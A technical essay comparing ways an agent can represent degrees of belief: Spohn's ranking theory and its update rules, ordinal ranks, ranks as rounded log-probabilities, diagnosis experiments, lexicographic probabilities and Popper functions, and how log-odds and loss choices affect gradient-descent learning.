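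$$\kappa(\text{tautology}) = 0, \qquad \kappa(\text{contradiction}) = \infty, \qquad \kappa(A \text{ or } B) = \min\{\kappa(A), \kappa(B)\}.$$

An agent disbelieves A if κ(A) is above 0, and believes A if it disbelieves not-A. A rank of 0 for A means only that the agent does not disbelieve A. Since "A or not-A" has rank 0, at least one of A and not-A must have rank 0, so the agent can never disbelieve both. If both have rank 0, it suspends judgement. The *two-sided rank*, κ(not-A) − κ(A), is positive if the agent believes A and negative if it disbelieves A.

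| Attitude to A | Rank of A | Rank of not-A | Two-sided rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Suspended judgement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm disbelief, open to revision | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Impossibility | ∞ | 0 | −∞ |

Spohn explains how ranking theory differs from probability theory by comparing propositions to teams of worlds. In probability theory, the worlds compete for shares of a fixed total, and a team's strength is the sum of its members' shares. In ranking theory, the worlds run a race, and a team does as well as its best runner.

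The minimum rule avoids the lottery paradox. "Some ticket wins" has rank 0, which is the lowest of the ranks of "ticket 1 wins", "ticket 2 wins" and so on, so at least one of these has rank 0. An agent that treats the tickets alike must give them all rank 0, so it suspends judgement about each ticket. In general, if an agent believes A and B separately, then not-A and not-B both have ranks above 0. So does "not-A or not-B", so the agent also believes "A and B". Kern-Isberner and colleagues point out that the designer can also set a higher threshold for belief, such as a two-sided rank above 5. The axioms hold if and only if beliefs are consistent and closed at every such threshold.

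Under this solution, the agent cannot believe that ticket 1 will lose, although most people would say that it will. The related *preface paradox* is a stronger objection to closure. An author believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that there is probably a mistake somewhere. If her beliefs are closed under logic, she must believe that the book contains no mistakes, however long it is. Anyone who finds her admission more reasonable than closure has a reason to keep using probabilities.

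### How ranks change

The rank of B given A is the extra disbelief that "A and B" attracts beyond the disbelief in A:

$$\kappa(B \mid A) = \kappa(A \text{ and } B) - \kappa(A).$$

Suppose that an agent comes to accept A with firmness n. Spohn's rule shifts all the worlds in which A is true by the same amount, so that the best of them has rank 0. It shifts all the worlds in which A is false by another amount, so that the best of those has rank n:

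$$\kappa_{\text{new}}(w) = \begin{cases} \kappa(w) - \kappa(A) & \text{if } A \text{ is true in } w,\\ \kappa(w) - \kappa(\text{not-}A) + n & \text{if } A \text{ is false in } w.\end{cases}$$

Differences in rank within each group stay the same, because news about A alone gives the agent no reason to change its views on what else holds if A is true, or if A is false. The rule is the counterpart of Jeffrey's rule for probabilities.

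Kern-Isberner and colleagues apply it to an agent that knows nothing about something called Tweetie, but assumes that Tweetie isn't a penguin. The agent first learns that Tweetie is a bird, and accepts this with firmness 2. Then, to its surprise, it learns that Tweetie is a penguin, and accepts this with firmness 1.

| World | At first | After "bird" | After "penguin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, not a penguin, flies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
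| Bird, not a penguin, can't fly | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bird, penguin, flies | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Bird, penguin, can't fly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Not a bird or a penguin, flies | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Not a bird or a penguin, can't fly | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Penguin but not a bird, flies | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Penguin but not a bird, can't fly | 8 | 10 | 9 |

At first, Tweetie flies in some worlds at rank 0 but not in others, so the agent suspends judgement about whether it flies. After learning "bird", the agent believes that Tweetie flies, because it does so in the only world at rank 0. After learning "penguin", the agent believes that Tweetie doesn't fly. The agent was already disposed to make this change, since the initial rank of "flies" given "penguin" was 4 − 1 = 3. A penguin that isn't a bird has a high rank throughout, so the agent firmly disbelieves that Tweetie is one, but strong enough evidence could still change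 its mind.

The agent can undo the last step and restore the middle column exactly by accepting "not a penguin" with firmness 1. However, the order of the news can change the result. Had the agent learned "penguin" first, it would already have believed "bird" with firmness 1, and accepting "bird" with firmness 2 would have left it at 2. In the table it ends at 3. The order matters because, as with Jeffrey's rule, the input specifies where the agent's belief ends up. In Prakash Shenoy's version of the rule, published in 1991, the input specifies how far the evidence moves the ranks. The news "bird" then adds 2 to every world without a bird, and "penguin" adds 2 to every world without a penguin. After subtracting a constant to bring the lowest rank back to 0, the agent reaches the last column in either order.

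Ranks also let Sophia revise her beliefs after the sunny Tuesday. In Huber's example, she initially believes with firmness 1 that Wednesday will be sunny, with firmness 5 that Tuesday will be wet, and with firmness 7 that forecasts are reliable. Huber also fills in ranks for every combination. Sophia accepts Monday's news about the forecast and Tuesday's sunshine, each with firmness 13. She ends up disbelieving, with firmness 11, that forecasts are always right. She still believes that she heard the forecast correctly, and she again believes, with firmness 1, that Wednesday will be sunny. Other starting ranks could have made her doubt her hearing instead, but with any starting ranks she would have reached an answer and had a complete set of new ranks to use at the next surprise.

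### Impossibility and the levels below it

Spohn's rule adds or subtracts finite amounts, so a world at rank infinity stays there whatever the agent learns. In his 1988 paper, he gave infinite rank only to the contradiction, so that an agent could never acquire a disbelief that his rules couldn't revise. Later versions allow infinite ranks for other propositions, and an agent acquires one if it accepts news with infinite firmness. But Huber notes that an agent can always give every consistent proposition a finite rank, however many possibilities there are. For instance, it can give rank 0 to every point where an infinitely sharp dart might land, because ranks don't have to add up to a fixed total.

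If an agent supposes something it has ranked as impossible, the conditional rank would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so theorists have to choose a value. Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl give everything rank infinity. Huber gives every consistent proposition rank 0, so an agent supposing the impossible would suspend judgement about everything else.

Spohn's original theory also allows disbelief stronger than any finite rank but weaker than infinity. It uses *ordinals*, which extend the whole numbers. The ordinal ω comes after all the finite numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and ω·2 comes after all of those. Spohn suggested that such ranks could represent beliefs that people hold stubbornly against seemingly unlimited counter-evidence.

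*Ordinal Conditional Functions for Nearly Counterfactual Revision* (Hunter, 2016) gives the example of a dog owner who initially assigns rank 10 to "your dog is overweight" and rank ω to "your dog can fly." Each report that the dog is overweight has a strength of 2. After five reports, the owner no longer disbelieves it, and after a sixth, the owner believes it. No finite number of equally strong reports that the dog can fly would make the owner believe it, although evidence stronger than ω would.

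The owner can also learn about flying dogs without believing in them. Suppose a flying dog with solid bones has rank ω and one with hollow bones has rank ω + 1. If someone explains that a flying dog would need hollow bones, the two possibilities can swap ranks. The owner's beliefs about real dogs stay the same, but if a flying dog appeared, the owner would now expect it to have hollow bones. If both possibilities had rank infinity, the ranking could not distinguish between them.

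Konieczny, in *Using Transfinite Ordinal Conditional Functions* (2009), argues that agents need several such levels. A doctor would give up beliefs about a patient's symptoms before medical knowledge, and medical knowledge before arithmetic. He doubts that any human or artificial agent can be absolutely sure of anything, so he would put even arithmetic on a very high level rather than at infinity. In his example of a driver, the facts about today's road have finite ranks. Worlds that break the rules of good driving start above ω, and worlds that break the laws of physics start above ω·2. Spohn's rule could move worlds from one level to another, so Konieczny restricts each revision to the level of the belief in question.

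Ordinal arithmetic can make the order of evidence matter again, which is a drawback. Adding a step before an infinite series leaves its length unchanged, so 1 + ω = ω, but adding one after it makes it longer, so ω + 1 is larger than ω. In Hunter's system, an owner who already puts flying dogs at rank ω can learn that a heavy flying dog is less plausible than a light one, and will rank the heavy one at ω + 1 and the light one at ω. If the same two pieces of information arrive in the opposite order, both kinds of dog end up at ω, and the difference is lost. The designer must also decide which evidence, if any, has infinite strength.

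### Ranks as exponents

Ranks follow rules much like those of probability because one can read them as exponents. Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, writes the probability of a world as a polynomial in a small number ε and keeps only the largest term. The rank is the exponent of ε in that term.

Suppose that two incompatible propositions A and B have probabilities of about $a\varepsilon^m$ and $b\varepsilon^n$, where a and b are numbers of ordinary size and m is smaller than n. Then

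$$p(A \text{ or } B) \approx a\varepsilon^m + b\varepsilon^n = \varepsilon^m\left(a + b\varepsilon^{\,n-m}\right).$$

As ε shrinks, the second term in the brackets vanishes, so the sum has exponent m, the smaller of the two. Adding probabilities therefore corresponds to taking the minimum of their ranks. Multiplying powers of ε adds their exponents, so multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding ranks. Dividing probabilities corresponds to subtracting ranks, which is why a conditional rank is a difference. Spohn gives an exact version of this derivation in which ε is an infinitesimal.

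The two-sided rank corresponds to log-odds. The odds on A are roughly ε raised to the power κ(A) − κ(not-A), or 1/ε raised to the two-sided rank. If ε is 0.1, one unit of two-sided rank equals about 10 decibels of log-odds. We can therefore treat a ranking function as a coarse log-odds scale that rounds to whole steps and assigns 0 to any proposition whose odds are close to even.

The rounding discards the coefficients a and b, which removes most differences between moderate probabilities. Darwiche and Goldszmidt (1994), in *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, note that if every probability in a problem lies between 0.05 and 0.95, a small ε gives them all rank 0. The resulting ranking function represents only that everything is possible.

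Ranks obtained by rounding ordinary probabilities can also violate the ranking axioms, because many small probabilities can add up to a large one. With ε = 0.1, a lottery ticket with one chance in 5,000 of winning gets rank 3. By the minimum rule, "some ticket wins" would also get rank 3, although it is certain and should have rank 0. The problem disappears if ε is infinitesimal, because no finite number of infinitesimal chances can add up to certainty.

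Ranking theory also lacks weighted averages. Spohn says it has no meaningful counterpart to integration, which probability theory uses to calculate expected values. Pearl recovers part of this by grading outcomes in powers of 1/ε. In his example, being caught in the rain without an umbrella has a utility of about −1/ε, and rain has rank 0 on a cloudy day and rank 1 on a clear one. On a cloudy day, going without an umbrella has an expected utility of about −1/ε, so one ought to take an umbrella. On a clear day, the small chance of rain cancels the large harm, and the expected loss is of ordinary size, which counts as bearable on this scale. If an action could lead to a disaster or to an equally great success, and the two come out at the same grade, the method can't settle whether to take the action without a further assumption about attitudes to risk.

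### Measuring ranks without probabilities

Spohn doesn't regard ranks as rounded probabilities. Kern-Isberner and colleagues argue that the translation doesn't justify reading them that way, because defining belief as a probability of at least 1 − ε brings back the lottery paradox. They prefer to develop ranking theory independently, as a theory of belief. But if ranks aren't probabilities, we need another account of what it means to disbelieve something to degree 7 rather than 6.

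Matthias Hild and Spohn answered this in 2008 by measuring ranks through *contraction*, which means giving up a belief without adopting its opposite. Spohn's rule does this when n is 0. When the agent gives up its belief in A, every world in which A is false becomes more plausible by the old rank of not-A, while the other worlds keep their ranks. If a world without A goes from less plausible to more plausible than a world with A, the old rank of not-A must have been larger than the original gap between their ranks. An observer can detect this change by having the agent give up its belief that neither world is the real one, and seeing which of the two it stops disbelieving. Enough of these comparisons determine all the ranks except for the choice of unit, which is like the choice between metres and feet for lengths.

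Since the unit is arbitrary, this method cannot show whether one person's rank of 7 reflects firmer disbelief than another's. Huber suggests basing the unit on evidence, so that the rank of A is the number of independent, minimally reliable sources that would have to report A before the agent stopped disbelieving it. He admits that real sources are rarely independent or minimally reliable, and treats sources that are both as a theoretical standard.

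Huber also proves that an agent's beliefs and conditional beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence, and would stay so after any finite series of experiences, if and only if its grades of disbelief obey the ranking axioms and update rules. This is a strong argument for ranks if one accepts closure as a goal. It cannot persuade someone who has already rejected that goal, like the writer in the preface paradox. Huber presents the result as advice for agents that want only true beliefs, and as many of them as possible.

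### Testing ranks on cars that won't start

In the 1990s, researchers were interested in ranks partly because experts struggle to give precise probabilities. A mechanic may not know whether a fuel pump fails once in 800 or once in 1,200 starts, but can easily say that a failure would be surprising. If diagnosis worked as well with ranks, experts would not need to give precise probabilities.

*An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (Henrion, Provan and colleagues, 1994) tested this on a probabilistic model of a car that will not start. The model contained nine specific faults, such as a bad battery or an empty tank, three catch-all categories for other causes, and ten possible findings. The researchers built 116 test cases by starting, for each fault, with the most likely result of every test and then removing the results one at a time, beginning with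 the most expensive test. They diagnosed each case with the original probabilities and again after converting these to ranks. Ranks produced a set of faults tied for most plausible. They scored 1/n if the true fault was among the n tied faults, and 0 otherwise. The numerical model's score was the probability it gave to the true fault.

Ranks worked best with ε at 0.1 or 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the average number of tied faults fell from seven with one finding to 1.21 with ten. The two methods' average scores stayed close, rising from about 0.15 to 0.47. Neither scored higher even with all the findings, because some faults were indistinguishable in the model.

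The faults in the original model were rare, with an average initial probability of 0.00036. Henrion and colleagues made them more common in steps. The two methods performed almost identically up to an average of 0.033, but ranks did much worse at the next two steps, 0.089 and 0.214. The conversion to ranks probably explains why the drop was so sharp. With ε = 0.1, any fault with a probability of 0.1 or more gets rank 0, so the agent doesn't disbelieve it even before seeing evidence. The most common fault had a probability of 0.091 when the average was 0.033, just below that limit, and 0.23 at the next step.

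The result supports using ranks to diagnose machines whose parts seldom fail, although Henrion and colleagues caution that they tested only one simple model. The test cases were also favourable, since each contained only the findings most typical of its fault, whereas mechanics also see cars with misleading symptoms.

Darwiche and Goldszmidt ran a parallel study on a similar car model, comparing how ranks and probabilities ordered six faults under eight combinations of findings. With ε = 0.2, the two orders matched in all eight cases, if ties among ranks were broken suitably. With ε = 0.02, ranks put the wrong fault first in three cases. In all three, the fuel gauge read empty and the most probable fault was an empty tank, but ranks put a bad fuel pump first. The smaller ε had erased information about when the engine should start.

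The strength of belief differed more than the order did. Darwiche and Goldszmidt explain this with a chain of events in which each event has a probability of 0.8 if the one before it happened and 0.2 if it didn't. If the first event happens, the probability of the second is 0.8, that of the third is 0.68, and that of the eleventh is barely above 0.5. With ε = 0.2, an agent using ranks believes in every later event with firmness 1, however far along the chain it is. A single break in the chain is enough to make a later event fail, and a single break has rank 1 wherever it occurs. Each additional place where a break could occur therefore makes failure more probable but doesn't change its rank.

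They found a similar difference when one hidden cause has several effects. Suppose the cause starts at rank 5 and each observed effect counts for one rank in its favour. Through the first four observations, the agent expects the next effect to be absent. After the fifth it suspends judgement, and from the sixth it believes the next effect will occur, always with firmness 1. The corresponding probability would rise gradually with each observation.

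### A learner with beliefs

Häming and Peters, in *Making a Reinforcement Learning Agent Believe* (2012), added a ranking function to a program that learns by trial and error. The program used *Q-learning*, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. The ranking function represented beliefs of the form "in this situation, this action is best", which were used to filter the program's choices. The program had to find its way across a sphere of 128 points to a goal worth 100 units of reward. It received its approximate distance from the goal, along with an irrelevant random colour. In every situation it chose among four kinds of move, labelled from "best" to "worst" by how they changed its distance from the goal, but it had to learn the value of each label.

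The experiments compared four schemes for turning the estimates into beliefs. The simplest adopted a belief whenever one action had the highest estimate. The second also required that the program had just taken that action. The third required the action to have had the highest estimate often enough, and the fourth required it to have done so sufficiently more often than its closest rival. With 25 colours, averaged over 500 runs, the third and fourth schemes were the slowest of all, and only the simplest learned faster than plain Q-learning. Its advantage was larger with 225 colours.

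A person could also read what the program had learned. After 100 rounds of a version with six colours, it held 18 beliefs about the best action, one for each situation, and 14 were correct. It had adopted and later dropped 11 others, a kind of revision that ranks are meant to allow. But the task was artificial, and Häming and Peters compared their program only with plain Q-learning, so we can't tell whether the ranks helped or whether any filter based on simple rules would have done as well. Three of the four schemes made learning slower, which suggests that the way beliefs enter the ranking function matters at least as much as having a ranking function.

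Storing a rank for every world is hard in larger problems. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible worlds, so 30 features already give more than a billion. In *Iterated Revisions in Large and Noisy State Spaces Using Ranking Functions*, Häming and Peters propose storing only the worlds that the agent has encountered. They acknowledge that this can give implausible results after repeated revisions, because the rule needs the distances between all the worlds. Pearl instead stores ranks for each feature given its direct causes and adds them up to get the rank of a world. The car models used this method, which requires the designer to know which features depend on which.

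It is less clear whether people's own beliefs behave like ranks. Kern-Isberner and colleagues reported in their later survey that nobody had yet tested the theory directly on people's judgements of disbelief, though some experiments had tested it indirectly. For example, when people hear that Lisa has an essay to write, and that she studies late in the library whenever she has one, they readily conclude that she will do so. They become reluctant once they also hear that she will study there if the library is open. Marco Ragni and colleagues found in 2017 that ranking functions reproduce this reluctance only with further assumptions about people's background knowledge.

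People often ignore how rare a disease is when they judge what a positive test means. In a 2011 study, Peter Juslin and colleagues found that people did this less when given the numbers in logarithmic form. The researchers suggested that people find it more natural to combine information by adding than by multiplying, which would favour ranks and decibels equally. Ranks are harder to use in experiments than probabilities because the scale has no natural reference points between 0 and infinity, whereas most people have some idea of what a 30 or 70 per cent chance means.

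## What does decisive evidence do in each representation?

So far the pump's alarm has had a likelihood ratio of 100, and the agent needed several alarms before it stopped believing that the pump was fine. Suppose the owner fits a new sensor that sounds in every failure and, according to its maker, in only one check in a billion when the pump is working. Its likelihood ratio would be a billion, or 90 decibels. An alarm this strong would be *decisive evidence*, meaning evidence that should make a well-functioning agent reverse a firm belief. The agent again starts with a credence of one in a million that the pump has failed, and the new alarm sounds.

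### One alarm in four representations

An agent that works in log-odds adds 90 decibels of evidence to its prior of −60 and gets 30, or a probability of about 0.999. An agent that stores probabilities gets the same result by conditioning. If it had started with a credence of exactly 0, it would have stayed there, because conditioning can only rescale existing credences.

A vacuous belief doesn't change either, because as each probability in the set moves up, another takes its place. But if the set runs only from 0.000001 to 0.999999, or −60 to +60 decibels, the alarm moves it to between +30 and +150. The lowest probability in the set is then 0.999, so members that spanned almost the whole range from 0 to 1 now differ by at most about a thousandth.

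Strong evidence can make a precise prior unnecessary. The essay *Bayesian Inference with Partially Specified Priors* gives the example of someone who eats an unknown berry, then gets a positive result from a poison test that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Wondering whether the prior probability of poison was 2.8 or 2.9 per cent is then a waste of time, because both lead to about 97 per cent. One reader of the essay suggests working backwards from the decision and asking only whether the prior was above some minimum. That minimum depends on the strength of the test. The essay mentions 10⁻²⁰ as a prior that would be too small, but this test multiplies the odds by only about 1,000 (30 decibels), so even a prior of one in a trillion would leave a risk of just one in a billion.

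For an agent that uses ranks, each step here stands for a factor of ten. Under Shenoy's version of the update rule, the alarm has strength 9, and "the pump has failed" starts at rank 6. Six of the nine steps lower that rank to 0, where the agent suspends judgement. The other three raise the rank of "the pump is fine" from 0 to 3, so the agent now believes with firmness 3 that the pump has failed.

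| What the agent stores about a failure | Before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −60 decibels | +30 decibels |
| Probability of one in a million | 0.000001 | 0.999 |
| Probability of exactly 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vacuous belief | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Credal set with limits | 0.000001 to 0.999999 | 0.999 to almost 1 |
| Finite two-sided rank | −6 | +3 |
| Infinite two-sided rank | −∞ | −∞ |

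### How strong can an alarm be?

The maker's figure of one false alarm in a billion describes a sensor in working order. Suppose that in one check out of 10,000 a fault makes the sensor sound whatever the state of the pump. The probability of an alarm from a working pump is then

$$0.0001 \times 1 + 0.9999 \times 0.000000001 \approx 0.0001.$$

Even if the alarm is certain to sound in a failure, its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.0001, or 10,000. The alarm therefore adds at most 40 decibels of evidence instead of 90, which raises the agent's log-odds from −60 to −20 decibels, a probability of about 1 per cent. Reducing false alarms from working sensors to one in a trillion would still leave the agent at about 1 per cent.

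Ranks give the same limit. A false alarm can come from a faulty sensor (rank 4) or a working one (rank 9), so the minimum rule gives it rank 4. The agent's two-sided rank rises from −6 to −2, so it still believes that the pump is fine. The credal set with limits now runs from 0.01 to almost 1, so the alarm is no longer decisive. As with the jammed sensor, a second alarm from the same source adds almost nothing if the fault persists. A second sensor with independent faults adds another 40 decibels and brings the agent that started at −60 decibels to a probability of 0.99.

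The agent may also hear about the alarm second-hand, from an operator who phones to say that it has sounded. Suppose the sensor is as good as its maker claims. If the agent uses probabilities, its credence in a failure rises steadily with its credence in the alarm, up to 0.999. If it uses ranks, it believes in the failure exactly as firmly as it believes in the alarm, up to firmness 3. Growing surer about the alarm after that does not make it any surer of the failure. Spohn (2009), in *A Survey of Ranking Theory*, compares this behaviour to a spring with a stop.

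Arguments have the same kind of limit as sensors. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report which concludes that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. This is the probability of the catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound, and what a reader needs is

$$p(X) = p(X \mid A)\,p(A) + p(X \mid \text{not } A)\,p(\text{not } A).$$

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening in that case, then p(X) is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. One in a thousand is not a harsh estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted.

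The sensor maker's figure is also the conclusion of an argument. If the maker's analysis has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and a badly designed sensor would give a false alarm in one check in ten, the agent should again put the probability of a false alarm at about one in 10,000.

When an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, doubt about the argument should raise that probability, because almost any other figure would be higher. Similarly, doubt should lower a probability close to 1. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities doubt could as easily lower a probability as raise it, but there the correction is small anyway. Alexander (2010) draws the same distinction in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, which begins with an election model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. If one such model in a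 thousand contains a serious mistake, and is then no better than a coin toss, the incumbent's chance of losing is about one in 2,000.

Correcting for the chance that an assessment is flawed can change the log-odds greatly. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ (−400 decibels) that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. The paper argues that the upper limit on the risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. An agent that stored −400 decibels would treat the assessment as infallible.

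An argument may conclude that something is impossible, so that its probability is 0 if the argument is sound. Its overall probability can still be positive, because the argument may be wrong. If an agent stores that 0 as its overall probability, conditioning can never raise it, however strong the evidence that the argument was wrong.

### Ten weak reports

Suppose that instead of an alarm the agent has reports from ten technicians who each inspected the pump separately and noticed a vibration. Technicians notice a vibration in 45 per cent of inspections of failed pumps and 15 per cent of inspections of working ones, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 3, or 4.8 decibels. Ten reports add about 48 decibels, which takes the agent from −60 to −12 decibels, a probability of 5.6 per cent. Together they are stronger evidence than the single alarm from a sensor that develops a fault once in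 10,000 checks. Three more reports would take the agent past even odds. This calculation assumes that the technicians make their mistakes independently.

Converting probabilities to ranks can erase this evidence. Darwiche and Goldszmidt convert a probability by counting how many times it can be divided by ε before the result exceeds 1. With ε = 0.1, the count is zero for both 0.45 and 0.15, so a report has the same rank whether or not the pump has failed. The agent therefore stays at −6 however many reports it receives.

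Choosing ε = 0.2 leads to the opposite error. The probability 0.15 now has rank 1 and 0.45 still has rank 0, so each report moves the agent one full rank, equivalent to a factor of 5. A prior of one in a million has rank 8, and ten reports take the agent from −8 to +2. It then believes that the pump has failed, although the correct probability is 5.6 per cent. Such rounding is often harmless, and the car diagnoses of Henrion and colleagues were equally good with either value of ε. It does harm here because the agent makes the same small error in the same direction ten times.

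A ranking theorist would reply that nobody should get ranks by rounding probabilities. Kern-Isberner and colleagues treat the strength of evidence as a free parameter that describes how the agent came by the information. The method for measuring ranks also leaves the choice of unit open. In Spohn's example, someone might read in a sensationalist newspaper that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle, read it in an article by a famous zoologist, or go there and see them. They would accept the same proposition each time, but with different firmness. The agent can therefore count one technician's report as one step and an alarm as several. It could also keep the original unit and use fractions, since Spohn's general definition allows any non-negative real number as a rank. If one step stands for a factor of 3, the agent starts at about −12.6 and ends at −2.6, which agrees with the log-odds.

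This is a good answer, because nothing in the axioms makes ranks ignore weak evidence. But someone now has to say how many technicians' reports should count as much as one alarm, and ranks were attractive partly because experts did not have to supply such numbers. A smaller unit also worsens the minimum rule's problem with lottery tickets, where many small probabilities add up to a large one. With steps of a factor of 3, three incompatible faults with a probability of 1/9 each have a combined probability of 1/3, so the rule is wrong by a full rank. With steps of a factor of 10, it takes about ten equally probable faults to produce the same error. A theorist who refuses to read ranks as probabilities need not call this an error, but then cannot use the figures of 45 and 15 per cent to decide how much a report should count.

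### Evidence the agent had ruled out

Suppose an agent is certain that the pump cannot fail and that the alarm cannot sound while the pump is working. Then the alarm sounds. The agent had given this a probability of 0, so conditioning on it would require dividing 0 by 0, which is undefined. Halpern notes in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* that this problem matters in game theory, where a player may need a plan for moves it is sure its opponent will not make.

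An agent can run into this problem without being dogmatic, because the infinitely sharp dart always lands on a point that had probability 0. If an agent learns that a fairly thrown dart hit one of the exact points 1/4 and 3/4, it should presumably give each a probability of 1/2, but the formula again gives 0/0. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, proves that every assignment of probabilities has uncountably many "trouble spots", genuine possibilities whose probability is zero, infinitesimal, vague or missing. He concludes that the usual ratio is not an adequate analysis of conditional probability.

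With a credal set, the generalized Bayes rule still gives an answer if at least one member gave the evidence a positive probability.

A *Popper function*, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, makes conditional probability the basic notion. It gives a number C(A | B) for every pair of propositions, even if B has probability 0. Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, list its axioms. Every proposition has probability 1 given itself. For any fixed B that the agent doesn't treat as impossible, the numbers C(A | B) behave like ordinary probabilities. If two propositions each have probability 1 given the other, supposing either has the same effect. Finally, there is a multiplication rule:

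$$C(A \text{ and } B \mid D) = C(A \mid D) \times C(B \mid A \text{ and } D).$$

An ordinary probability is a conditional probability in which the condition, D, is true in every case. For the pump, the rule then makes the probability of an alarm and a failure equal to the probability of an alarm times C(failure | alarm). Both ordinary probabilities are 0, so any value of C(failure | alarm) satisfies the rule. If a designer sets it to 0.9, the agent's credence in a failure rises from 0 to 0.9 when the alarm sounds.

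The designer has to choose that number, because nothing else in the agent's beliefs determines it. Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, observes that one can combine the ordinary part of one Popper function with another's conditional probabilities given propositions of probability 0. So an agent has to store separately what it would believe if one of those propositions turned out to be true.

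*Lexicographic probabilities* represent that opinion as a list of distributions in order of priority. Halpern describes an agent with a main hypothesis about how the world works, a second one in reserve, and so on. When evidence arrives, the agent drops every distribution that gave the evidence probability 0 and conditions the rest on it.

| Distribution | Pump fine, no alarm | Pump failed, alarm | Pump fine, false alarm |
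|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reserve | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Here the alarm rules out the main distribution, and the agent's credence in a failure becomes 0.9. Brickhill and Horsten show that Popper functions, lexicographic probabilities and one kind of infinitesimal probability are interchangeable if one ignores infinitesimal differences. But these differences can affect choices in a way that no Popper function can represent. In an example from Halpern, the main distribution gives two outcomes equal probability and the reserve favours the first. The agent prefers a bet on the first outcome when the prizes are equal, but any increase in the prize for the second reverses its preference.

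None of this would help the agent in the earlier example that started with a credence of 0 in a failure and thought a false alarm had one chance in a billion. It had not ruled the alarm out, so the ordinary formula applies and still gives a credence of 0. With a list of distributions, it would keep its main one, because the alarm was merely improbable. Oddly, an agent that is certain the pump cannot fail can change its mind if it thinks false alarms are impossible, but not if it takes the more reasonable view that they happen once in a billion checks.

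The agent can also get stuck after recovering once, because conditioning on the alarm leaves only distributions that give "the alarm sounded" probability 1. If a technician then shows that the noise came from the pump next door, the agent has no distribution left that allows for this. Spohn credits William Harper with first noticing this problem for Popper functions, and compares it to the trouble AGM has with repeated revisions. Spohn solves it by attaching an ordinary probability distribution to each rank. An agent that accepts the alarm with firmness 2 moves its original distribution to rank 2 instead of discarding it, and strong enough evidence that there was no alarm can restore that distribution.

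### The number or the rule?

A logical inductor can recover from a day of zero credences, so whether a stored 0 is permanent depends on the update rule. But an agent cannot work out a better credence from the 0 alone. To let the agent recover, the rule needs further information, such as a reserve distribution or a set of ranks.

The inertia of a vacuous belief also depends on both the set and the rule, because the agent could learn if the designer either limited the set or changed the rule.

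A designer can therefore keep the starting beliefs away from the extremes and use the ordinary rule, or allow extreme beliefs and give the agent a richer rule that requires it to store more. For something like the pump, the first option seems better, as long as the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true one. Evidence about real machines is almost never strictly impossible, because sensors and technicians make mistakes. Popper functions and reserve distributions don't help with evidence that is merely very improbable.

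## How does the representation change learning by gradient descent?

A neural network learns by gradient descent rather than by conditioning, so it can be very slow to give up a mistaken belief even if none of its credences is exactly 0 or 1. How slow depends on how it represents its credences and on the loss function its designer chooses.

Networks that answer yes-or-no questions usually store log-odds. The last layer produces a logit z, which can be any number, and the *sigmoid* function converts it to a probability:

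$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The ordinary conversion from log-odds z to probability p is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is in natural logarithms instead of decibels (one natural unit is about 4.34 decibels). A small change in z changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at even odds, but about one in a million when p is one in a million.

### Four ways to correct one mistake

Let y be 1 if the pump has failed and 0 if it hasn't. The most common measure of error is *log loss*, which is −ln p if the pump has failed and −ln(1 − p) if it hasn't. Its slope with respect to p is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)). A learner that stores the log-odds z needs the slope with respect to z, which is p(1 − p) times as large, or p − y.

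An older choice of loss is half the squared error, ½(p − y)². Its slope with respect to p is p − y, so its slope with respect to z is (p − y)p(1 − p), and this time the factor p(1 − p) does not cancel.

Suppose a learner gives a probability of one in a million that the pump has failed. The pump has failed, and a trainer repeatedly shows the learner this fact, using a step size of 0.1. For simplicity, this example assumes the learner can change its stored number freely. In a real network, a logit depends on many weights that also affect other predictions.

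| What the learner stores | Measure of error | Gradient | Steps to reach one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | Log loss | p − y | 148 |
| Log-odds | Squared error | (p − y)p(1 − p) | About 10,000,000 |
| Probability | Log loss | (p − y)/(p(1 − p)) | Overshoots on the first step |
| Probability | Squared error | p − y | 7 |

With log-odds and log loss, the logit starts at −13.8 and rises by almost 0.1 at each step until p gets close to one half. With log-odds and squared error, the first step raises the logit by only 0.0000001, and the learner takes nine million of its ten million steps to raise p from one in a million to one in 100,000. Such a learner is *saturated*, meaning that its output is so close to 0 or 1 that its updates almost vanish.

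A learner that stores the probability and uses log loss has the opposite problem. Its gradient is a million, so one step takes its "probability" to about 100,000. The designer could cap the result at 1, but then a single example would make the learner certain. A step size of 0.0000005 would take it to one half in one step, but it would then need about 560,000 more steps to reach 0.9, so no single step size suits both the edge and the middle of the scale.

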